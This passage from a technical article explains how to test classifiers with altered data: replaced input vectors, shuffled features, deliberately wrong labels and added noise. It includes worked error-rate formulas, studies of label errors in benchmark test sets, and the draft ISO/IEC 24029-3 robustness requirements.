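CCD did best on average, but if FPR95 has the meaning given above, CCD would still flag half of the normal rows to catch 95% of the unknown class. In a test set of 1,000 cases with r = 10%, it would reject about 450 of the 900 normal cases to catch 95 of the 100 foreign ones.

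Plain confidence was barely better than guessing, and on some tables it was much worse. In a table of hand gestures, the classifier's confidence was typically 0.98 for known gestures from familiar sources, 0.51 for known gestures from new sources and 0.76 for the unknown gesture. A confidence threshold on this table would reject known gestures from new sources before it rejected the unknown gesture.

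CCD is designed to correct for this by leaving some of the known sources out of the examples and scoring their rows as if they were new. It then compares each test row with these scores, using both confidence and several measures of distance. Its AUROC was 6.9 points higher than that of the strongest competing method, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out the second-smallest class instead of the smallest, CCD's AUROC was only 68.9%, so the result also depends on which class is unknown.

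Results on images also depend on the foreign inputs. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports results for eight detectors with CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, as the normal data. Every detector had an AUROC above 99.9% when the foreign inputs were handwritten digits. The AUROCs were between 85% and 93% when the foreign inputs came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. They fell to between 63% and 76% when CIFAR-100 was the normal data and CIFAR-10 supplied the foreign inputs. In *AOE* (2026), the FPR95 of one detector ranged from 1.25% for pictures of house numbers to 36.7% for CIFAR-100.

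A tester can therefore make almost any detector look good by choosing very unusual inputs. Random numbers are often easy to detect. For example, hardly any of the about 34 billion ways to fill a grid of 35 black or white squares look like letters. Files that the system might receive by mistake make a more useful test, particularly those that closely resemble its normal inputs.

### Replacing a single feature

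A milder test replaces one feature at a time. The tester shuffles that feature's values among the cases and leaves the other features and the labels alone, as if one sensor's readings had gone to the wrong records. The resulting rise in the error rate is the feature's permutation importance:

importance of feature j = d_j − e

where d_j is the error rate after shuffling feature j in all cases. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give a more general formula that also works for other measures of loss, and credit the idea to Leo Breiman's work of 2001. If the tester shuffles the feature in only a share r of the cases, chosen at random, the mixture formula applies with d_j in place of d.

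The result of shuffling a single feature depends on the classifier, which is often not true of replacing the whole vector. Most of the vector still describes the original case, so the label is usually still correct, and d_j measures how much the classifier's decisions rely on feature j. Every shuffled value also occurs somewhere in the data, so no clipping is needed.

A feature can be informative and still have a low importance. Sürmeli and colleagues shuffled each blood value in their swap detector to measure its importance. When the detector used all nine values, shuffling the average size of the red cells lowered the performance score by only 0.06, and four other values had an importance of zero. When it used just two values, shuffling average cell size lowered the score by 0.21. With nine values, the classifier can get much of the same information from the other values, partly because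 the analyser calculates three of the nine from the rest.

Shuffling a feature can also exaggerate its importance. If two features are closely related, shuffling one of them produces combinations that never occur. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that a classifier's predictions for such points can be far from its original predictions, so even an irrelevant feature can seem important.

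One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features do not predict. Suppose a child weighs 20 kg and an adult weighs 77 kg, while their heights predict 19 kg and 80 kg. Exchanging the weights gives a child of 77 kg. Exchanging only the differences from the predictions, +1 kg and −3 kg, gives a child of 16 kg and an adult of 81 kg. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this method can still produce values outside the valid range, so they convert each feature to a normal distribution before shuffling and convert it back afterwards.

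The restricted version measures only what a feature adds to the others. If the other features predict it perfectly, shuffling doesn't change its values, so its importance is zero even if the classifier gives it a large weight.

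## Wrong expected outputs

Wrong expected outputs cannot change a fixed classifier's decisions, so they test only the scoring procedure, meaning the files, programs and people used to compare decisions with labels and report an error rate. The tester can calculate in advance the error rate this procedure should report.

### The error rate to expect

Suppose the tester picks a share r of the cases at random and changes each label to one of the other K − 1 classes, all equally likely. If the classifier was right about a case, its decision no longer matches the label, so the case becomes an error. If the classifier was wrong, the new label matches its decision with probability 1/(K − 1), and the case then counts as correct. An altered case therefore counts as an error with probability

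(1 − e) + e(1 − 1/(K − 1)) = 1 − e/(K − 1)

Using this as d in the mixture formula for replaced vectors gives

measured error = e + r(1 − eK/(K − 1))

In the running example, with two classes, e = 5% and r = 10%, the tester changes 100 labels. About 95 belong to cases the classifier got right, and these now count as errors. The other 5 or so belong to cases it got wrong, and these now count as correct. The number of errors rises from 50 to 50 + 95 − 5 = 140, or 14%, the same rate as when the tester replaces vectors with ones from the other class.

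| Altered share r | Measured error, 2 classes | Measured error, 26 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14% | 14.5% |
| 30% | 32% | 33.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.4% |

With two classes and r = 50%, the labels are random, so every classifier scores 50%. With K classes, the labels become random at r = (K − 1)/K, which is 96% for the letters.

Wrong labels can change other scores much more than they change the error rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases belong to a rare class and the classifier gets everything right. After the tester changes 10% of the labels, about 9 of the 10 rare cases still have the rare label, but so do about 99 common cases. The classifier's recall, the share of cases with the rare label that it assigns to the rare class, falls from 100% to about 8%.

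Scores based on confidence are also sensitive to wrong labels. For two classes, the formula is (1 − 2r)e + r. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives a more general version, in which r is multiplied by the sum of a case's scores under the two possible labels. That sum is always 1 when the score is a count of errors, but it has no upper limit for log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded class. A decision made with 99.9% confidence has a log loss of 0.001 if the label agrees and 6.9 if it doesn't, so 10% wrong labels would raise the average from 0.001 to about 0.69.

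### Recovering the real error rate

Solving the formula for e gives

e = (e′ − r) / (1 − rK/(K − 1))

where e′ is the measured error. With two classes, e′ = 14% and r = 10%, this is 4% / 0.8 = 5%.

This formula is useful when the tester knows roughly how many labels are wrong but not which ones, for example after checking a small sample. A tester who planted the errors does not need it, since the record shows which labels to restore. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisy test cases are worth one perfectly labelled case and found that the number can be surprisingly low. In the running example it is about four, if each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

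The estimate depends heavily on r. If the tester assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong but 12% actually are, the measured error is 15.8% and the formula gives e = 7.3% instead of 5%. The denominator also shrinks as r grows, so at r = 30% any chance error in e′ becomes 2.5 times as large in the estimate of e.

The formula also assumes that wrong labels are no more common on the cases the classifier gets wrong than on the others. Without that assumption, the result for two classes is

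e′ = e + r − 2u

where u is the share of cases that have a wrong label and that the classifier also gets wrong. Those cases count as correct, because the two errors cancel. If the errors are independent, u is re and the earlier formula follows. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) expresses the same dependence as a covariance between the classifier's accuracy and the local rate of wrong labels.

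Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, show how much this can matter for a good classifier. If a spam filter has a real error rate of 0.5% and 6% of the labels are wrong, the measured error can be from 5.5% to 6.5%. At 5.5%, the inverse formula gives an impossible error rate of −0.6%, which shows that the errors are not independent.

When several people have labelled each case, a classifier can be scored without choosing a single right label for each one. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, compares the problem to marking a quiz with answer keys in poor handwriting, where the student's answers are also evidence of the right answers. Su's method therefore combines the classifier's decisions with all the labels to estimate the score directly, with a margin of error.

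### Checking the scoring procedure

The table shows what some common faults would do to the running example. The last column gives the flip rate at r = 10%.

| State of the procedure | Clean | r = 10% | r = 30% | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | 5% | 14% | 32% | 0% |
| Program reads an old copy of the labels | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Program compares the decisions with themselves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
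| Classifier receives the label and copies it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Labels and cases are out of order | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Tester draws the new label from both classes | 5% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 0% |

The last fault occurs when the tester picks each new label at random from all the classes, including the original one. With two classes, this leaves half of the "altered" labels unchanged.

A single test will rarely give exactly 14%, because the number of altered labels that fall on the classifier's 50 errors varies by chance. Most results lie between 13.2% and 14.8%. From the record, you can count how many of the 100 altered cases were already errors. If that number is x, the new error count must be exactly 150 − 2x. If the count is off by even one, the program dropped a case, counted one twice or misread a label.

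If any prediction flips, either something besides the labels changed or the labels are reaching the classifier. Labels can reach it through a file name that contains the class or a feature calculated from the label. They can also reach a classifier such as TabPFN if someone includes the test cases among its labelled examples.

The check misses leaks from features that don't change when the label is altered. Suppose a medical data set includes the drug that each patient received after the diagnosis. The drug reveals the diagnosis, but changing the recorded diagnosis doesn't change the drug. The classifier's decisions stay the same and the error rate rises exactly as predicted, even though the clean error rate was far too low. To find such leaks, the tester has to find out when and how each feature was recorded.

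Labels that were already wrong don't make the prediction less accurate, because the formula uses the rate at which decisions differ from the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are right. The tester can detect these accidental errors only if the classifier's real error rate is known from another source. If a carefully checked test set gave an error rate of 5% and the clean set gives 6.8%, the same formula implies that about 2% of the clean set's labels are wrong. This assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which is often doubtful.

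### Estimating how many errors are still undiscovered

Planted errors can also test the people who check the labels. This is the use that Mills made of planted bugs. The tester plants 50 wrong labels, and reviewers who do not know where they are look for errors. They find 40 of the 50, or 80%. They also find 20 wrong labels that nobody planted. If they found 80% of those errors too, then

real errors = 20 / 0.8 = 25

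so about 5 remain undiscovered. With only 50 planted errors, the 80% has a 95% margin of about 11 points either way, which puts the number of real errors between 22 and 29. Chance variation in how many of the real errors the reviewers happened to find widens this range further.

The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find, but errors planted at random are probably easier. In a collection with 1,000 classes, a random wrong label is usually absurd. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) notes that people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. A reviewer will notice a tiger labelled "CD player" at once but may overlook one labelled "cheetah".

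Cormack and Kołcz published figures that allow a test of the requirement, even with only two classes. Their data include 80,476 emails with careful labels from the organisers of TREC, a series of evaluations of search and filtering systems. Each email also has two labels from web users. If we take the organisers' labels as right, the first user's label was wrong for 5,535 emails. The second user, acting as the reviewer, would expose 4,068 of these errors, or 73%.

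Suppose a tester had planted errors by reversing the labels of random emails. The second user was right about 93% of all emails, so would have exposed about 93% of the planted errors. The tester would then estimate 4,068 / 0.93, or about 4,370, real errors, which is 21% too low. This is probably because some emails are hard for everyone, so the second user tends to make mistakes on the same ones as the first. The organisers' errors could explain part of the difference, since both users may be right where the organisers are wrong.

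The second user also disagreed with 4,045 labels that were right, so about half of the disagreements were false alarms. Someone needs to confirm the unplanted errors before including them in the calculation.

A tester can make planted errors more realistic by choosing difficult cases and giving them wrong labels that people often confuse with the right ones. A tester who has a list of past corrections can do better by putting the old wrong labels back. But somebody found those errors, so they may be easier to detect than the ones everybody has missed.

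### When label errors change the order of two classifiers

Random label errors make classifiers look more alike. With two classes, if a fraction r of the labels is wrong, the expected difference between two measured error rates is the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2r. If the real error rates are 5% and 7%, the measured ones are 14% and 15.6% at r = 10%, and 32% and 32.8% at r = 30%. The better classifier still has the lower expected error as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With K classes, that limit rises from one half to (K − 1)/K.

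In a single test, the order can still reverse by chance. Suppose the two classifiers disagree on 60 of the 1,000 cases, and the better one is right on 40 and the other on 20. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the better classifier almost always scores higher. At 30%, it scores lower in about one test in ten.

More test cases reduce this risk. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a fixed labelling budget, the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers is to label as many cases as possible once each. The usual practice is to collect several labels for each case and take a majority vote. Suppose the tester can collect 3,000 labels, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. With three labels on each of 1,000 cases, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, so 94% of the real difference between the classifiers remains. With one label on each of 3,000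 cases, only 80% remains, but having three times as many cases reduces the chance variation by a factor of 1.7, which outweighs the smaller difference.

Systematic labelling errors can reverse the ranking of two classifiers, however large the test set is. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of lions, tigers and cheetahs, and the labellers recorded 40% of the tigers as cheetahs but made no other mistakes. Classifier A mistakes 10% of the tigers for lions, classifier B mistakes 12% of them for cheetahs, and both get everything else right, so A is better. On the tigers, however, A matches the labels in 0.9 × 60% = 54% of cases, while B matches them in 0.88 × 60% + 0.12 × 40% = 57.6%. B scores higher because it makes the same kind of mistake as the labellers.

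Chen, Ye and colleagues proved a more reassuring result in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), which also applies to this example. They assume that the right label is more common in each class than any particular wrong one, and that errors within a class do not depend on the input. A perfect classifier then has the highest expected accuracy, equal to one minus the share of wrong labels. A classifier close to that maximum must also be fairly close to perfect. In the example, a classifier 1 point below the maximum could have a real error rate of up to 5%. The theorem does not guarantee that the better of two imperfect classifiers, such as A and B, will score higher.

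Good classifiers are especially hard to compare when the labels have more errors than the classifiers do. Cormack and Kołcz consider two spam filters with real error rates of 0.5% and 1%. If 6% of the labels are wrong, the weaker filter's measured error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 7%, which contains the stronger filter's whole range of 5.5% to 6.5%. Their data suggest that this problem is often smaller in practice. They ranked 17 filters by comparing them in pairs, once against the organisers' labels and once against the web users' labels. The two rankings differed only in that two pairs of neighbouring filters swapped places.

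### Label errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt and colleagues looked for accidental errors in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they first used confident learning to find suspicious ones. A model gives each case a probability for every class, without having trained on that case. The threshold for each class is the model's average probability for that class over the cases labelled with it. If a case labelled "tiger" has a probability for "cheetah" above the cheetah threshold, it counts as a likely error. The method uses these counts to estimate the number of errors, then flags that many cases, starting with those where the probability of another class exceeds that of the given label by the most.

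Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged case, or at a sample of them for the two largest collections. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged 3.3% across the collections and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to about 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw. It was 5.8% for the 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

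These are low estimates, because the workers never saw the cases the method had not flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which brings the estimate for the whole set close to 20%. In most of these cases, the photograph fitted two labels. Only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs clearly belonged to a different class from the one recorded.

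Removing the errors that the workers had confirmed hardly changed the ranking of 34 image networks. But the ranking changed greatly when the researchers used only the 1,428 photographs for which most of the workers had agreed on a different label.

| Network | Agrees with original label | Agrees with corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% (1st) | 66.3% (29th) |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.5% (20th) | 73.7% (2nd) |
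| ResNet-18 | 6.5% (34th) | 82.4% (1st) |

NASNet-large is much larger than ResNet-18. The researchers suggest that larger networks are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels, as classifier B does with the tigers. They could not tell whether the networks learned these mistakes from the training labels or developers selected for them by tuning the networks on wrong test labels. The choice of photographs may also explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 network proposed the corrected labels, which could favour networks that make similar decisions.

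The ranking reverses on only 1,428 photographs, 2.9% of those with a single known right label, so the reversal has little effect on the overall ranking. To see when it would matter, the researchers removed correctly labelled photographs at random. Once the 1,428 made up 9% of the remaining set, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels. These networks are now several generations old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

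### Wrong labels in training

Wrong training labels harm a classifier less when the errors average out. Chen and colleagues give an example with eight possible inputs and a 25% chance that any label is wrong. With eight training examples, a classifier that fits every label also learns the wrong ones and gets 75% of clean test cases right. With 32 examples, most of the labels for each input are right, and the classifier that fits them best gets every clean test case right.

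In theory, random errors in the training labels can do little harm. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calculates that with 1,000 classes, an ideal classifier's accuracy on clean labels would drop off only when more than 99.9% of the training labels were wrong. In the test labels, however, each additional 1% of random errors raises a good classifier's measured error by about 1 percentage point.

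Systematic errors in training labels are more harmful than random ones. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) trained 22 kinds of classifier on 15 tables of data with deliberately altered labels. One method, Robust GBDT, performed only modestly worse with random errors in 40% of the labels. They also tested biased errors, which affect one group of people and mostly go in one direction, such as recording poor patients with high blood pressure as healthy. Biased errors in just 7% of the labels reduced the AUROC of another method, ResNet, by 4.4% on average.

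An experiment that puts wrong labels in both the training and the test data cannot separate the effects of the two. Al-Sabbagh, Hebig and Staron (2020) did this in *The Effect of Class Noise on Continuous Test Case Selection*, using a classifier that predicts whether lines of code will fail a test. Precision, the share of the classifier's positive decisions that match the label, fell from 99.7% to 80.1% as the noise level rose from 0 to 60%. By their definition, 60% noise meant changing about 30% of the labels on lines that occurred more than once. Those changes in the test data alone would lower the precision of a perfect, fixed classifier to 77% or less, so the measured fall does not show that the classifier got worse. They also kept no record of which labels they had changed, and their program may have changed some twice, which would have left the real noise level below the stated one.

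## Choosing low, medium and high levels

The statement "12% errors at the high level" has no definite meaning until the tester gives three more numbers: the size of the change, the share of cases altered and the number of features changed in each case. To see how much they matter, take a linear classifier that weights 100 features equally, with every test case at distance 1 from the decision boundary. If the tester adds independent Gaussian noise to only k of the features, the score varies less than with noise in all 100, by a factor of √(k/100), so

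flip rate = r · Φ(−1 / (σ√(k/100)))

Each row below could reasonably carry the name "high".

| σ | Share of cases altered | Features changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 25 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 25 | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 100 | 3.1% |

The highest flip rate is ten times the lowest. For this classifier, noise with σ = 2 in 25 features has the same effect as noise with σ = 1 in all 100. If the weights were unequal, the effect would depend on which 25 features the tester chose.

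The simplest design for numerical noise adds it to every feature of every case and varies only σ. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues kept the noise strength at 0.2 and increased the share of noisy cases. If the tester picks those cases at random, the mixture formula for replaced vectors also applies. Testing low, medium and high shares then measures the same quantity three times, whereas increasing σ affects decisions further from the boundary.

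### Measured errors

If the tester knows what errors occur in use, those errors are usually the best basis for the levels. Suppose a thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the temperatures in the training data have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Noise with σ = 0.5/5 = 0.1 imitates the thermometer's errors. The low level could represent the instrument as specified, the medium level the worst condition maintenance staff accept, and the high level an instrument that is failing unnoticed.

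An error given as a percentage of the reading can't be used directly as σ. If a pressure gauge has an error of 10% of the reading, and the readings average 100 units with a standard deviation of 5, the error is about 10 units, or two standard deviations, so σ is 2, not 0.1.

The clean readings already contain some measurement error. If its standard deviation is τ, adding independent noise of the same size raises the total to √2 · τ, or about 1.4τ, because the variances add. To imitate an instrument with twice the error, the tester has to add noise with standard deviation √3 · τ, or about 1.7τ.

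The draft ISO/IEC standard on the robustness of neural networks describes two ways to find out which errors matter. The first starts by dividing up the conditions in which the system will work, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car. The second starts from disturbances seen in real data, such as reports of failures in the field. The draft recommends the first at the beginning of a project, when there is no experience to draw on.

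For clerical errors, the measured rate determines r rather than σ, and it is often very low. If 4.3 in 1,000 blood samples are swapped, a realistic test set of 1,000 cases contains about four swaps, which is too few to measure their effect. But the expected rise in the error rate is proportional to r, so the tester can replace 30% of the vectors and scale the measured rise down to the real swap rate.

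### Signal-to-noise ratio and human performance

Sound and radio engineers often state noise strength as a signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. For features scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, the ratio is 1/σ². In decibels it is −20 log₁₀ σ, so σ = 0.1 is 20 dB, σ = 0.5 is about 6 dB and σ = 1 is 0 dB. The ratio is convenient when the tester knows its value in real recordings. However, all variation in the feature counts as signal, including variation unrelated to the class, such as how loudly a person speaks when the task is to recognize the word.

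For pictures and sound, the tester can use human perception as the reference for setting levels. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) mentions the option of limiting the noise to what people cannot perceive. The expected output then almost certainly stays right, but this only gives a low level. For higher levels, the tester can show noisy letters to several readers and increase σ until they start to misread them. The medium level might be the σ at which they read 99% of the letters correctly, and the high level the σ at which they read 90% correctly.

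A program can outperform people, so when people fail at a task, the information may still be in the data. In the experiment with altered blood-sugar results, a program detected the alterations better than laboratory experts did. With a table of numbers, people may be unable to judge even the clean cases.

### The minimal-separation method

Siedel and colleagues propose a limit that requires no knowledge of real errors or human perception. The tester measures the distance between every pair of test cases from different classes and takes half of the smallest one:

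ε = ½ · min distance(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all pairs with different labels

The tester then adds uniform noise that moves each case by at most ε. Noisy copies of cases from different classes can never overlap, so some decision boundary could classify every copy correctly. The researchers therefore describe any loss of accuracy at this level as avoidable in theory. They express it relative to the accuracy on the clean set:

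relative change = (accuracy with noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

Distance here means the largest difference in any single feature. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest pair of images from different classes differs by up to 54 of the 255 brightness steps in a pixel, so the noise can change every pixel by up to half that, or 27 steps. This limit, ε, is 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows three networks with the same design, two of which were trained on images with added noise.

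| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise up to ε | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| Noise up to 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| Noise up to 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

The third network had the best relative change because noise corrected more of its decisions than it made wrong. But it was less accurate than the second network with or without noise, so relative change alone is not enough to choose between them.

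The same method gave a much milder test on an artificial data set with two features and 4,674 cases. ε was only 0.004, and the accuracy of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, fell from 99.53% to 99.41%. Setting the level by minimal separation works for comparing classifiers on one data set, but the resulting test is not equally hard on different data sets.

Accuracy also shows no special change at ε. For the CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, it had already fallen to 76.7% at a noise level of 0.07, and it kept falling past ε, to 37.5% at 0.15. Siedel and colleagues acknowledge that other noise levels work as well for measuring robustness, and advise testers who know the specific disturbances in an application to use those too.

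One reason may be that ε depends on only two cases, and most cases are probably much further from the other classes. Relying on two cases also makes the method fragile. If two nearly identical test cases have different labels, perhaps because one label is wrong, ε is almost zero. The tester therefore needs to calculate ε before planting any wrong expected outputs. For a less fragile limit, the tester could measure the distance from each case to its nearest neighbour from another class and use half the distance that, say, 95% of cases exceed, but then some noisy copies from different classes could overlap.

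### When noise makes the right answer unknowable

Adding noise to an input can change the correct label, depending on what the label describes. A diagnosis describes the patient, so noise in the blood values cannot make it wrong, although it can make it impossible to infer. Other labels describe the input values themselves. If the task is to label any reading above 100 degrees "too hot", and noise raises a reading from 99 to 102, the correct label becomes "too hot", so the tester should recalculate it from the noisy reading. If the task is to detect when the machine is actually too hot, the original label is still correct.

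Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. Taking the picture lost the information needed to tell which it is. Adding noise loses more information because it spreads out each class, so the classes overlap more. Zhang and Sun found that disturbing the inputs raised the lowest achievable error in every data set they examined.

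A small example with one feature and two equally common classes shows how large this effect can be. The values in one class are normally distributed around −1 and those in the other around +1, both with standard deviation 0.5. The best rule chooses the class by the sign of the value. It fails when a value lies more than two standard deviations from its class mean, towards the other class, so the lowest achievable error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

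Independent Gaussian noise leaves the centres where they are and increases the variance of each class from 0.25 to 0.25 + σ². The sign is still the best guide, so

best achievable error = Φ(−1 / √(0.25 + σ²))

The next table compares this limit with a slightly worse classifier, which chooses the upper class only if the value is above 0.3.

| σ | Best achievable error | Error with the boundary at 0.3 |
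|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 18.6% | 19.4% |

At the high level, no classifier could do better than 18.6% here, so an error rate of 20% doesn't indicate a serious weakness. The worse classifier's error rate is 2 points above the lowest possible rate on clean data and less than 1 point above it at σ = 1. As with replaced vectors, the better classifier's error rate rises more, by 16.3 points compared with 15.1 for the worse one.

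The signal-to-noise ratio alone does not determine this limit. If the class centres are −0.5 and +0.5 and the standard deviation within each class is 1, the feature's total variance is still 1.25. Noise with σ = 1 therefore gives the same ratio as before, but the best achievable error rises only from 30.9% to 36.2%.

In practice, nobody knows the exact class distributions, but a tester can roughly estimate the lowest achievable error by training other classifiers on noisy data. This limit cannot be higher than the true error rate of any classifier at the same noise level. In Siedel and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with noise up to ε, the network trained without noise got 40.7% of the images wrong, compared with 11.7% for the best of the other networks. At least 29 points of the first network's error were therefore avoidable, apart from chance variation. On their artificial data, with noise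 up to 0.03, the ordinary random forest got 5.6% wrong, compared with 5.3% for the best of eight versions trained with noise. Most of that error may be unavoidable, though a different kind of classifier might still do better.

Zhang and Sun calculate a limit for a stricter measure, certified robust accuracy, which counts a case only if a proof shows that the decision is right for every input within a set distance. On CIFAR-10 their upper limit is 67.49%, and the best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Under the minimal-separation argument, a classifier could be right on every image and on everything within ε of it. The two results differ because that argument concerns a fixed collection of images, each with one certain label, whereas Zhang and Sun allow for classes that overlap.

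The second view is more useful for judging errors on new cases. In the example with centres at −1 and +1, the classes overlap, but any finite sample has some gap between its closest cases from different classes. A boundary that winds between the sample's cases could classify all their noisy copies correctly and still make more errors than the sign rule on the next sample.

### Keeping the label or dropping it

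When labels are uncertain, the tester can ignore them and count only how many of the classifier's decisions change. The test can then use large amounts of unlabelled data from the system's real work, and no one has to decide whether a very noisy J is still a J.

The drawback is that a changed decision is not always a fault. In the example with centres at −1 and +1, even the best classifier changes about 18% of its decisions at σ = 1.

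If the tester keeps the label, the error rate measures how often the decision is wrong, which is usually what matters in use. The rate also falls when noise corrects a wrong decision. However, it includes cases that no classifier could get right, and the tester can only estimate how many there are.

The ISO/IEC draft allows both approaches. It defines robustness as the ability of a system "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". One of its methods compares performance under normal and abnormal conditions, which requires labels. It defines stability as the ability to give the same output despite specified disturbances, which a tester can check without labels. A third property, sensitivity, allows the output to change within limits. For example, adding a positive phrase to a text should not greatly reduce a classifier's confidence that the text is positive.

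For numerical noise, both measures are worth reporting at the low and medium levels, where the label is still a fair standard. Once human readers can no longer recognize the original class, the error rate is useful only alongside an estimate of the best achievable error. Without that estimate, the tester can still check whether the classifier's confidence falls as the inputs become unreadable.

### Equal names for different alterations

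Three alterations can differ in severity even when all are labelled "high". The table applies typical levels to the sign rule from the example with centres at −1 and +1. The levels are σ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for numerical noise, and r = 1%, 10% and 30% for the other two alterations. The replaced vectors come from random cases.

| Alteration | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical noise | 2.5% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
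| Replaced input vectors | 2.8% | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| Wrong expected outputs | 3.2% | 11.8% | 30.9% |

The classifier never receives the expected outputs, so a higher error rate when they are wrong doesn't show that it copes worst with them. The error rates depend on the chosen σ and r, and there is no natural way to convert a standard deviation into a share of cases. The tester could get the same error rate as with high noise, 18.6%, by making only 17% of the expected outputs wrong. The two results would still mean different things, because the noise changes about 18% of the classifier's decisions and the wrong expected outputs change none.

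Level names can mean the same thing for every alteration if they refer to how often the conditions occur. "Low" might stand for an ordinary day, "medium" for the worst day in a month and "high" for the worst day in a year, with σ and r taken from the records for each alteration. A given level would then be equally rare for every alteration, though not equally harmful. Otherwise, the names only put the results for one alteration in order. The same caution applies to the five severities in ImageNet-C, a collection of digitally damaged photographs.

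### What the draft standard requires

The draft is ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. These requirements come from the text of 8 December 2025, which may still change. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and in June the ISO/IEC catalogue still listed the standard as under development. BSI, the British standards body, marks *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026) as "current" in its catalogue, but that document is the same draft, issued for comment.

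The draft leaves developers to define low, medium and high and to choose values for σ, r and the acceptable loss of performance. They should describe the type, variability and intensity of each disturbance and justify their choices. They must also state whether the test conditions fall within or outside the system's intended use. For a system that recognizes the German spoken in Germany, background noise is within the intended use, but Austrian German is outside it. A high level of noise can also be outside the intended use, for example if it exceeds anything a working microphone would produce.

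Developers must set a threshold for acceptable performance loss before the assessment, based on the task, the conditions of use and existing knowledge, so that nobody can choose a limit that the classifier happens to meet. The system counts as robust in the tested respect if its performance loss is smaller than the threshold. If developers have no basis for a threshold at the start of the project, they can set one during development after measuring a baseline. This is practical, but it is a weaker safeguard if the baseline comes from the same disturbances as the final test.

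A threshold can also be too strict for even the best classifier to meet. In the example with centres at −1 and +1, the best classifier's error rises by 16.3 points at σ = 1, so a threshold of 10 points would fail it and every classifier that matches its error on clean data. A classifier that always gives the same answer would pass, because noise doesn't change its error. It therefore helps to set one threshold for the rise and another for the error rate itself, and to compare both with an estimate of the best achievable error.

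The draft requires developers to test each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Separate tests can miss serious problems. Suppose a case lies at distance 1 from a flat decision boundary. A sensor drift that moves it 0.5 towards the boundary doesn't change the decision on its own, and noise with σ = 0.25 alone changes it with a probability of 0.003%. With both, the case starts two standard deviations from the boundary, and the probability rises to 2.3%.

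Three alterations, each either left out or applied at one of three levels, give 63 altered sets, and not all of them are worth running. The useful combinations have several disturbances that affect the inputs and tend to occur together, such as poor light and rain for a camera. Combinations with wrong expected outputs add little information, because the tester can calculate their results from the label formula. For example, the sign rule has an error rate of 18.6% at σ = 1, and making a random 10% of the expected outputs wrong as well raises it to about 24.8%.

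Once the system is in use, the draft requires regular checks against the same thresholds with new, representative data, more often where the risks are higher. These data can also show whether the original low, medium and high levels still fit. For example, an aged sensor may produce as much noise in normal use as the developers originally classed as high.

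## Comparing each level with the clean set

Suppose noise raises the error rate of classifier A from 5% to 20% and that of classifier B from 12% to 22%. B's error rate rises less, but A still makes fewer errors. Which one counts as more robust to noise depends on which of the common measures is used. In the table, e is the error rate on the clean set and e′ is the error rate with noise.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Better |
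|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the level | e′ | 20% | 22% | A |
| Rise in points | e′ − e | 15 | 10 | B |
| Ratio to the clean error | e′ / e | 4.0 | 1.8 | B |
| Relative loss of accuracy | (e′ − e) / (1 − e) | 0.158 | 0.114 | B |
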